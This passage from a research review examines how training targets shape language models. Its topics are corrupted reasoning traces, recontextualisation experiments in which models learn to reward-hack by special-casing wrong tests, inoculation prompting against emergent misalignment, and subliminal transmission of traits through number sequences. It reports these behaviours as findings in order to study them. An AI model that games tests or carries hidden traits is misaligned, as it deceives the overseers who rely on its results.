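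The value of extra tokens also differed between the studies. On familiar Wilson mazes, the student with swapped traces scored 83.3%, compared with 10.0% for the one without traces. On iGSM problems with 15 operations, the scores were 19.9% and 24.7% respectively. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as written reasoning on a task whose parts can be computed in parallel, but could not replace step-by-step reasoning. The maze students may have explored several branches in parallel, which would fit this pattern, but nobody has shown that they did.

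Other differences are harder to assess. The answer to a maze is a list of moves, so the student can build it step by step even after a useless trace, while the answer to an iGSM problem is a single number. The maze students trained on a fixed set of 500,000 problems, whereas the iGSM students trained on about 51 million newly generated ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained a student on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. They did not run this test with swapped traces, which would help explain the disagreement. If a student trained on swapped traces did even worse on the longer searches, the number of sequential steps would be a good explanation. If it did better, the task or the training set-up would be a more likely one.

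### Correct traces that show different steps

Few developers would train on swapped traces deliberately. More often they choose between procedures that both write correct steps, such as a solver that computes only the quantities the question requires and one that computes every quantity in the problem. Puduppully and colleagues trained students on both kinds of trace. The percentages of correct final answers in the available runs were:

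| Quantities computed in the training traces | Exactly 15 operations | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those required, first run | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Only those required, second run | 99.1 | 81.3 | 47.3 |
| Only those required, twice the training | 99.7 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| All, first run | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| All, second run | 90.1 | 78.2 | 67.0 |

Computing everything was worse at 15 and 20 operations but better at 23, where both runs beat all three runs with the shorter traces by at least 8.5 points. This result is among the most relevant here to how a procedure affects generalisation, because every final answer and every step was correct in both datasets. Computing everything probably helped at 23 operations because the extra quantities made the traces longer, so the students had already practised writing long traces before they reached the longer problems. Matching the lengths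 of the traces would test this. Five runs is also a small sample when two of them can differ by ten points.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed information from correct traces. Each step in the full traces repeats the current row of letters and lists the remaining operations, while each step in the reduced traces gives only the operation and its result. On three-step problems, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% with the full traces to 95.6% with the reduced ones. On seven-step problems, which were longer than any in training, it fell from 85.4% to 67.6%, so a test limited to familiar lengths would have missed most of the difference.

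Some of the solver's habits carried over to new questions. In the usual iGSM training data, every question asks for the last quantity in a chain. Puduppully and colleagues took test problems and asked about a different quantity, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The share of correct answers whose trace included an unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in one set with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a set with more irrelevant facts. Most of the unnecessary quantities were steps towards answering the original question, so the student had partly learned to compute towards the end of the chain regardless of the question.

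### Wrong steps with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, gave students wrong reasoning followed by the right answer. Their students answered questions about a text, and a program wrote the traces, which name the type of question and quote the relevant fact. In the wrong version, the program chose the wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The percentages of correct final answers were:

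| Dataset | Student | Correct trace | Wrong trace | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| bAbI QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4 | 86.2 | 96.5 |

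Training on correct traces did better than training on wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training without traces did best in three. The table supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces don't reliably improve answers, but not the stronger claim that a trace's content is irrelevant, because differences reach 11 points in one direction and 8 in the other. Many of these questions also need only one or two facts from the text, so a student may be able to answer them without using the trace. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions.

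Occasional errors in a trace may do little harm. Liang and colleagues damaged 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps in their three-step training problems by replacing or deleting two of the four parts of each affected step. Accuracy on seven-step problems stayed between 90% and 92%, compared with 89% without damage. A student trained mostly on correct operations can average over the bad examples, much as it can with random label errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong traces can help when they are close to the student's own style, but the final answers in those traces are wrong too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

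### Reinforcement learning after corrupted traces

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can change or remove what the model learned from the traces. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They collected the model's own mistakes, sorted them into six types, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step, and wrote a program to insert them into correct solutions. The program changed either the first or the last calculation and carried the wrong number through the rest of the solution.

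They then varied whether the trace or the final answer was wrong:

| Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong |

The experiment used one clean dataset and 360 corrupted ones, covering six types of error, two positions, these three combinations and ten levels of corruption from 10% to 100%. After fine-tuning, each student model was trained with reinforcement learning on the full GSM8K training set, with a reward for correct answers. The main score is the share of test problems that a student solves in at least one of two attempts.

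Fine-tuning alone gave 43.6% with clean data and an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, clean data gave 60.7%, and the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of that. The largest gap between a corrupted dataset and the clean one fell from 43.6 points before reinforcement learning to 1.8 points after it.

Of the three combinations, only wrong traces with correct answers have the same final answers as the clean dataset. Fine-tuning on them did the least damage, while fine-tuning on correct traces with wrong answers did the most. The averages above therefore overstate the harm from wrong steps alone.

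Misra and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They point to a student that was first fine-tuned on eight short additions with wrong sums and reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. However, the scorer accepted an answer only if it followed a fixed marker, and the students without fine-tuning wrote poorly formatted solutions, so some of this gain may come from learning the format. Fine-tuning on eight additions with correct sums led to 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach form better than correct ones, so the eight-point gap between two such small datasets suggests that these results vary a lot by chance.

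They also found almost no correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning. However, the later scores of the GSM8K students were nearly identical, which left little variation to predict and weakens this result. All the scores come from GSM8K test problems, so students with equal scores could still behave differently on other kinds of problems.

In the mazes, reinforcement learning did not erase the effect of the earlier traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their students further on 10,000 mazes, with these results at the last checkpoint:

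| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 89.6 | 99.5 |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 62.4 | 81.9 |
| Wilson | Drunkard's Walk | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Searchformer-style | Depth-first | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| Searchformer-style | Drunkard's Walk | 91.2 | 99.2 |

On depth-first mazes, the gap between the Wilson students grew from almost nothing to 19.5 points. Some of the maze students were still improving at the last checkpoint, so longer training might have closed the gaps. Misra and colleagues, by contrast, trained until performance levelled off. Still, the maze results show that reinforcement learning on the same problems doesn't automatically remove differences caused by earlier traces.

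### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Both of those studies based the reward on the final answer, an approach called outcome supervision. Process supervision gives feedback on each step instead, so it would also catch a student that reaches Beth's 6 by adding 4 and 2.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K to compare process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer. People labelled the errors in solutions. According to Puduppully and colleagues, both kinds of supervision led to about the same rate of wrong final answers, but outcome supervision produced more correct answers with wrong steps, a difference that scoring only final answers would have missed. Lightman and colleagues (2023) similarly note that grading MATH solutions by their final answers counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the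 right answer through wrong steps.

To separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the solutions, an experimenter can use identical solutions in both arms and change only their labels. A large reward model could stand in for people and label each solution twice, once as a whole and once step by step. If a solution has $T$ steps, then

$$z = \mathbb{1}(\hat a = a), \qquad z_t = \mathbb{1}(\text{step } t \text{ is correct}), \quad t = 1, \dots, T$$

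where $z$ is the outcome label and the $z_t$ are the process labels. When the whole solution is correct, both kinds of label are positive. When the answer is wrong, the process labels also show where the first mistake occurred. When a wrong step leads to a right answer, the two kinds conflict. An advantage for process supervision in this design would come from the additional information in the labels.

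Correct steps in the training data also don't guarantee correct steps on harder problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained their main student model only on correct traces. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of those invalid traces had the right format and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

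## Experiments that change the prompt under which targets were generated

A researcher can change the steps in a target without editing them by giving the generator a different instruction. A model told to pass every test will reason differently from one given only the problem, even if both write the same program. The student doesn't need to see that instruction. Generating targets under one prompt and training on them under another is called recontextualisation.

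### Honest programs written under a prompt that encourages cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner did this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used short programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem, for example, asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. To pass, a program has to special-case, which means returning the wrong value for that particular input. Azarbal and colleagues counted any such program as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

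1. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and a program for each problem. Its system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and threatened to withhold the reward otherwise. A second model, acting as judge, classed 28% of the outputs as hacks.
2. The researchers drew ten outputs per problem to find honest ones, then removed any hacks that remained. They also searched the result by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
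3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest outputs in two ways. In standard training, the examples kept the hack-encouraging prompt. In recontextualised training, they did not.
4. They tested the students on new problems from the same source, both with and without the hack-encouraging prompt.

The recontextualised student hacked significantly more often than GPT-4o-mini had before training, although every program it trained on was honest. The standard student hacked less often than it had before training.

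The two training sets differed only in the prompt, so neither the choice of problems nor mislabelled hacks can explain the gap between the students. A commenter pointed out that mislabelled hacks could still explain why the recontextualised student got worse than the untrained model. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check by hand, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed.

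Azarbal and colleagues attribute the result to the reasoning. A judge model found mentions of the test cases in 50% of the traces, a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and recognition that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest integer, the model that generated the trace considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then settled on the correct logic. Most traces were less suggestive. The researchers drew ten at random and called two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

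### What removing the prompt does to the gradient

One commenter recognised the method as prompt self-distillation, which developers use to make a model behave by default as it would under a carefully written prompt. A short calculation shows why the two students should differ. Let $s_H$ be the hack-encouraging prompt, $s_N$ the neutral one, and $\theta_0$ the parameters before training. If the model trains on its own unfiltered outputs under the prompt that produced them, the expected gradient at the start is zero:

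$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_H, x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_H, x)\right]_{\theta = \theta_0} = 0$$

In standard training, the only systematic push therefore comes from the filter, and it favours honest programs. With the neutral prompt in training, the expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_H, x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_N, x)\right] = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_H, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_N, x)\right)$$

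where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Each update now moves the model's behaviour without the prompt towards its earlier behaviour with the prompt. The filter still favours honest programs, but it leaves in the reasoning about tests, so the student gets two pushes in opposite directions. The zero in the first equation holds only for a student that trains on its own samples, and only at the start of training, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect rather than its size.

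Which push wins should depend on how much the student hacks already. A student that rarely hacks has little to learn from honest programs, while one that hacks most of the time has a lot to learn from them. Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the outputs of GPT-4o-mini, and the results fit this pattern:

| Student | Recontextualised training, compared with no training | Compared with standard training |
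|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | More hacking | More hacking |
| GPT-4o | More hacking | More hacking |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Less hacking, from a high rate | More hacking |
| GPT-4.1 | Less hacking, from a high rate | More hacking |

The comparison with standard training is more informative than the comparison with no training, because it went in the same direction for all four students. This result also helps rule out subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Azarbal and colleagues expected that subliminal learning would not transfer to a different base model, but they say it may contribute to the result for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

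### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

The reasoning is a plausible cause, but no one has yet tested this by training a student only on the programs. The hack-encouraging prompt could also have changed the programs themselves, for instance in how they handle unusual inputs. Azarbal also thought a run with rewritten reasoning would be useful.

A milder version would keep the reasoning but select honest outputs that don't mention the tests. Azarbal predicted that if this selection halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other students. These are guesses, but they show that the researchers did not expect explicit mentions to account for the whole effect in GPT-4o-mini.

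Another commenter suspected that the filter selected examples that could push the student towards hacking. Some problems offer no natural way to hack, and on those a model under pressure to cheat may talk about the tests and then write an honest program. If the filter removes the problems where hacking is easy, the remaining examples would show more of this behaviour. The researchers answered that drawing ten outputs per problem keeps many of the problems where hacking is easy. The reply is mostly right about which problems survive, since on a problem where the generator hacks 90% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including an honest output, compared with 10% for one attempt. The commenter then asked whether each problem contributed one honest output or all of them. If all were kept, problems where the generator rarely hacks would still supply most of the examples,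 much as easy questions do in rejection sampling. Both students trained on the same examples, so the filter could help explain the rise above the untrained model but could not by itself explain the gap between the students.

Azarbal and colleagues also reported that recontextualised training on honest outputs produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. A commenter rightly called this comparison misleading. The student in standard training saw an instruction to hack before every hack, so it could learn to follow the instruction rather than to hack by default. When the researchers also removed the instruction from the hacks, the student trained on them hacked the most.

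Another weakness is that the study used only 146 examples, so a different draw of outputs could change the result. One commenter asked how many runs it was based on. Another expected that much longer training on honest programs would eventually lower the hack rate, perhaps below its starting level. The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems. Azarbal and colleagues chose this because it makes the rise in hacking harder to blame on unfamiliar inputs, but the experiment therefore provides no evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour.

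### Keeping the targets and changing only the training prompt

Other researchers started from a fixed file of targets and added a prompt to it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become misaligned much more broadly, for example by expressing anti-human views in answers to unrelated questions. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code an educational context, which changed the apparent reason for writing it. The student still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misalignment did not appear.

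Two teams then developed this into a general technique at about the same time and gave their papers the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short system prompt asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then removed the prompt at test time. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to GSM8K problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered general chat questions in English but often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals, it answered in Spanish without them. This is an out-of-distribution test because the chat questions are unlike the mathematics problems, although language and capitals are visible features of the targets.

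A replication on Qwen2.5-7B gives exact shares. The table covers two test prompts that contain no instruction about language or capitals:

| Instruction in training | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| Neither trait | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
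| Speak Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
| Use capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Two words in the test prompt more than doubled one of the shares, so an effect size measured with a single test prompt can be far off.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment from all three datasets, and the models kept the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar results for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, where strong inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

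Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied whether the student can learn a useful skill from flawed targets. They trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Students trained with an inoculation prompt wrote more correct programs and fewer such hacks than students trained without one. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the student also did better than Qwen-2-7B did before this training. It probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks.

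Together, both teams' results and the perfect-labels experiment show that removing a prompt that explains the behaviour in the targets makes the student more likely to show that behaviour by default, and adding such a prompt makes it less likely. Azarbal and a larger group later applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification* (2025), where the model samples outputs under one prompt and is updated on them under another. Tan and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that an inoculating prompt can reduce specification gaming, the exploitation of flaws in the stated goal.

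### The meaning of the prompt or its mere presence

A student trained with a fixed prompt and tested without it faces an unfamiliar context, so it may show less of everything it learned, regardless of the prompt's content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation, meaning that the student expresses a trait mainly when some feature of the training context is present. If this were the prompt's only effect, any odd sentence would reduce the unwanted trait at test time as much as a description of that trait.

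The two teams anticipated this and trained students with control prompts. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues used a prompt stating that the model's code often has a subtle error, and a placebo with nearly the same wording stating only that users often ask for code. The first prompt prevented emergent misalignment, but the placebo did not, and a meaningless string of characters had no protective effect either.

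Wichers and colleagues ran an even better control with restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mention ambience always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this, so a student that relied on ambience would do badly. Telling the student in the training prompt that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, while the same sentence about food or shoe size did much worse. Each prompt's result is an average over at least ten training runs. The students all trained on the same reviews and scores, so the meaning of the prompt must account for a large part of the effect.

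Riché and Warncke then repeated seven experiments from these two papers, adding irrelevant prompts such as facts about planets, and the results were less consistent. When the students learned pairs of traits such as French and playfulness, some irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed traits that nobody had meant to suppress. In the experiment with Spanish answers in capitals, irrelevant prompts instead made the traits generalise better. In the insecure-code experiment in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Even switching from Qwen's default system prompt in training to "You are a helpful assistant" at test time reduced it.

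Riché and Warncke also tried thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that the student could not rely on one fixed sentence. This usually restored the wanted trait, but it often restored the unwanted one too, and with insecure code the protection disappeared. They conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the effect of inoculation in at least some experiments, but they can't determine how much. They used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and trained one student per condition, so their results on insecure code may differ from those of Tan and colleagues because of the model, the choice of irrelevant prompt, or chance.

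Some evidence is hard to explain by conditionalisation alone. In the study of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, inoculation prompts reduced misalignment more than placebos did, and part of the reduction remained when the prompt was present at test time. If training had only made the trait conditional on the prompt, the trait should have returned in full.

Tan and colleagues' student models also kept writing insecure code without the prompt, while their broad misalignment nearly vanished. Both behaviours came from the same targets and the same prompt, so a prompt that suppressed everything equally could not have reduced one so much more than the other. This argument is limited because the test for insecure code used requests much like those in training. The models wrote less insecure code on programming problems from other collections.

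Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning most directly by changing what a prompt meant to the student. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that the character Alice speaks German and the character Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob continued to speak Spanish. When they instead trained on the same answers under "You are a helpful assistant", Bob switched to German. When they skipped the first stage, training under "You are Alice" also made Bob speak German. The effect of training on the same targets under the same prompt therefore depended on what the student already associated with that prompt. A similar experiment with Spanish and capitals worked well for Bob but only weakly for Alice, so the method isn't reliable.

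### What makes a prompt protective

Tan and colleagues favour an explanation close to the gradient calculation above. If the prompt already makes the trait likely, the targets are less surprising, so there is less pressure on the student to change its behaviour in general. A prompt that strongly elicits the trait before training should then protect best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between elicitation and protection of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the hard-coded programs with Qwen-2-7B, none of the four inoculation prompts elicited any hacking from the untrained model, yet all of them worked better than no inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit either the narrow trait or emergent misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. So elicitation is a useful guide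 for choosing a prompt, but it can't be the full explanation.

Someone who worked on the project gives a slightly different account in a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that when the prompt asks for the behaviour, the model is being obedient by producing it. The commenter now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona. The standard student in the perfect-labels experiment fits this account. Its prompt led to hacks 28% of the time, its training data contained none, and it hacked less after training.

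The prompt's wording matters in ways neither theory predicts. In a task where students learned to agree with whatever the user said, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt that task to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated students rarely gave a genuine correction. A test that counts only agreement would not distinguish agreeing less often from correcting the user.

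Inoculation also leaves models able to show the trait under some prompts. Tan and colleagues gave the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to models trained on the educational version of the insecure code, and a small share of their answers became misaligned. The prompt doesn't mention misalignment, and the untrained model gave no misaligned answers under it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring a trait back put the model in an internal state similar to its state in training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording did, although the evidence is correlational and comes from one model family.

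*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning with a sentence that hinted at a loophole in the tests. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time, but almost never did so without the sentence. Inoculation and conditionalisation both predict this drop, so either or both could explain it. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general inoculation prompts have worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy training, the prompt normally affects both what the model writes and how it learns from it, so a comparison between the two settings changes two things at once.

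### Crossing the two prompts

To separate those two effects, an experimenter has to vary the generation prompt, the training prompt and the filter independently. The main studies cover these combinations:

| Study | Generation | Training prompts compared | Outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Hack-encouraging prompt | The same prompt, or none | Only honest ones, or only hacks |
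| Betley and colleagues, educational control | One set of insecure code | Plain or educational request | All |
| Tan and colleagues | One fixed set per task | None, inoculating or placebo | All, mostly with the unwanted trait |
| Wichers and colleagues | Fixed sets | Neutral, inoculating or unrelated | Flawed, half flawed, or clean |
| Riché and Warncke, pairs of traits | Prompt asking for both traits | Neutral, inoculating, rephrased or irrelevant | All |

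In every row, the generation prompt stays the same while the training prompt varies. Write $Y(g, t)$ for the hack rate, under a neutral test prompt, of a student trained on honest outputs that the generator wrote under prompt $g$, with prompt $t$ shown in training. Azarbal and colleagues measured the effect of the training prompt:

$$Y(s_H, s_N) - Y(s_H, s_H)$$

The effect of the generation prompt, which is the one that concerns target-generation procedures, is a different quantity:

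$$Y(s_H, s_N) - Y(s_N, s_N)$$

This comparison requires a student trained on honest outputs that the generator wrote without encouragement to hack. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference would probably be positive, because the recontextualised student's hack rate rose. Training the model on its own honest outputs under the prompt that produced them lowered its hack rate in one case, and would probably do so again with the neutral prompt. For GPT-4.1, the sign is much less certain. Its hack rate fell after recontextualised training, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen with outputs written under the neutral prompt.

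Wichers and colleagues added inoculation prompts to clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although the student trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. This matters for developers who can't tell which of their targets are flawed, because they would have to put the prompt in front of all of them.

The missing comparison would take little effort to run. The experimenter would generate outputs for the same problems under both prompts and keep those for which each prompt yields an honest program. The two programs should also agree on a large set of hidden tests, so that they compute the same thing. A third training prompt with irrelevant content would measure conditionalisation, and the evaluation should include a different kind of task, such as essays with a flawed marking scheme.

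Each student should then have a counterpart that trains on the programs alone. If the generation prompt makes a difference only when the reasoning is present, its effect comes from the reasoning, which anyone can read. If students trained only on matching programs still differ, the cause must be something in the code that the hidden tests do not detect.

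## Experiments that change the generating model's traits

Two generating models can differ in a trait unrelated to the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The copy then preferred owls too. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*.

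Most ways of matching two label sets rely on a person or a filter to judge that the targets have the same content. If a student model can acquire a preference for owls from numbers that look arbitrary to everyone who checks them, that judgment does not guarantee that the two sets are equivalent.

### From numbers to favourite animals

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model:

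1. The teacher is the model with a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It answers requests for number sequences.
2. A filter deletes outputs in the wrong format. A second model then deletes any sequence that it can connect with cats, for instance through 9 (nine lives) or 99, 97, 116 (the character codes for "cat").
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of these outputs without the teacher's system prompt. It then answers 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

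The untrained model named cats in 2.0% of its answers. After training, the average over six seeds was 67.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%.

Other traits changed more than a single word of the student's answers. When asked to describe a river, a student trained on numbers from a haiku-loving teacher wrote three short lines of verse. The student of a pirate teacher introduced itself as Captain Jack. Questions about rivers and animals are very unlike requests for numbers, so this is a much harder out-of-distribution test than most in the earlier experiments.

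The student trains without the teacher's prompt, so this is a case of recontextualisation, and the gradient calculation for the perfect-labels experiment predicts that the student will write numbers more like the cat-loving teacher. It does not predict any change in the student's answers about animals.

### Controls for the number experiments

Training on any number sequences could change which animals a model names, so a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait is a better baseline than the untrained model. Blank and colleagues trained such a student on numbers written under a neutral prompt. Its activations barely moved in the direction associated with each trait, while the activations of students whose teachers had the trait moved strongly in that direction.

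They also changed the base model of the teacher or the student, while keeping the preference for cats. The table gives the percentage of answers that named cats:

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
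| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Only the student that shared the teacher's base model acquired the preference. The filter is therefore unlikely to have just missed some references to cats, because the 14-billion-parameter student should have learned from ordinary references at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. Whatever in the numbers conveys the preference works mainly on a model that started from the same parameters.

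Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers within the responses, which destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Shuffling does not change how often each number appears, so in that experiment the overall frequencies alone could not have transmitted the teacher's preference. The 2026 paper compares the teacher to a random network, in which similar outputs need not come from similar inputs. A small change to the numbers could therefore prevent the student from recovering the teacher's preference.

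### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as follows: one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the training inputs. The theorem assumes that both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, that the teacher is close to $\theta_0$, and that the student's training is a single small step.

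The idea of the proof is short. Written for sampled text, it starts from the teacher's change in parameters, $\delta = \theta_T - \theta_0$. If $\delta$ is small, the teacher gives an output $y$ about $1 + \delta \cdot \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$ times the probability that the original model gives it. The average gradient on the teacher's outputs is then

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_T}}\left[\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\right] \approx F\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\left[\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

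because the gradient averages to zero on the original model's own outputs. The student moves along $g$, and the overlap between its movement and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot g \approx \delta^{\top} F \delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\left[\left(\delta \cdot \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\right)^2\right] \ge 0$$

Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one gradient step on a loss $L_T$, so $\delta = -\eta \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because an average of squares can't be negative, the student's step then lowers $L_T$ or leaves it unchanged, to first order. This holds even if $L_T$ concerns animals and $x$ is a request for numbers.

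If the student starts from different parameters, its gradients no longer match those that link $\delta$ to the teacher's outputs. The product is then not a square, so it can have either sign. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar argument using the derivatives of the two networks, which are identical only at a shared starting point.

The theorem gives the direction of the push but not its size. The overlap is zero if the outputs on $x$ don't reveal the teacher's change at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that guarantees nothing about later steps or about a teacher far from the starting point. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the experiment with cats, where the teacher has the same parameters as the untrained student and differs only in its prompt, so $\delta$ is zero. The filter is a further complication, because the student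 imitates only the outputs that pass it. Egan and colleagues infer from the theorem that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait, which goes further than its assumptions allow.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the push lasts beyond the first step. They used another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which the teacher is a small network that learns to classify handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial parameters and learns to match only the other three outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits, the student classified 55.3% of them correctly on average over 100 seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing.

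At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification. Their cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This small but persistent overlap therefore produced nearly all the learning about digits. This student saw exact output values, which contain more information than sampled text, so the result may not apply to language models trained on a few thousand sequences.

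### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

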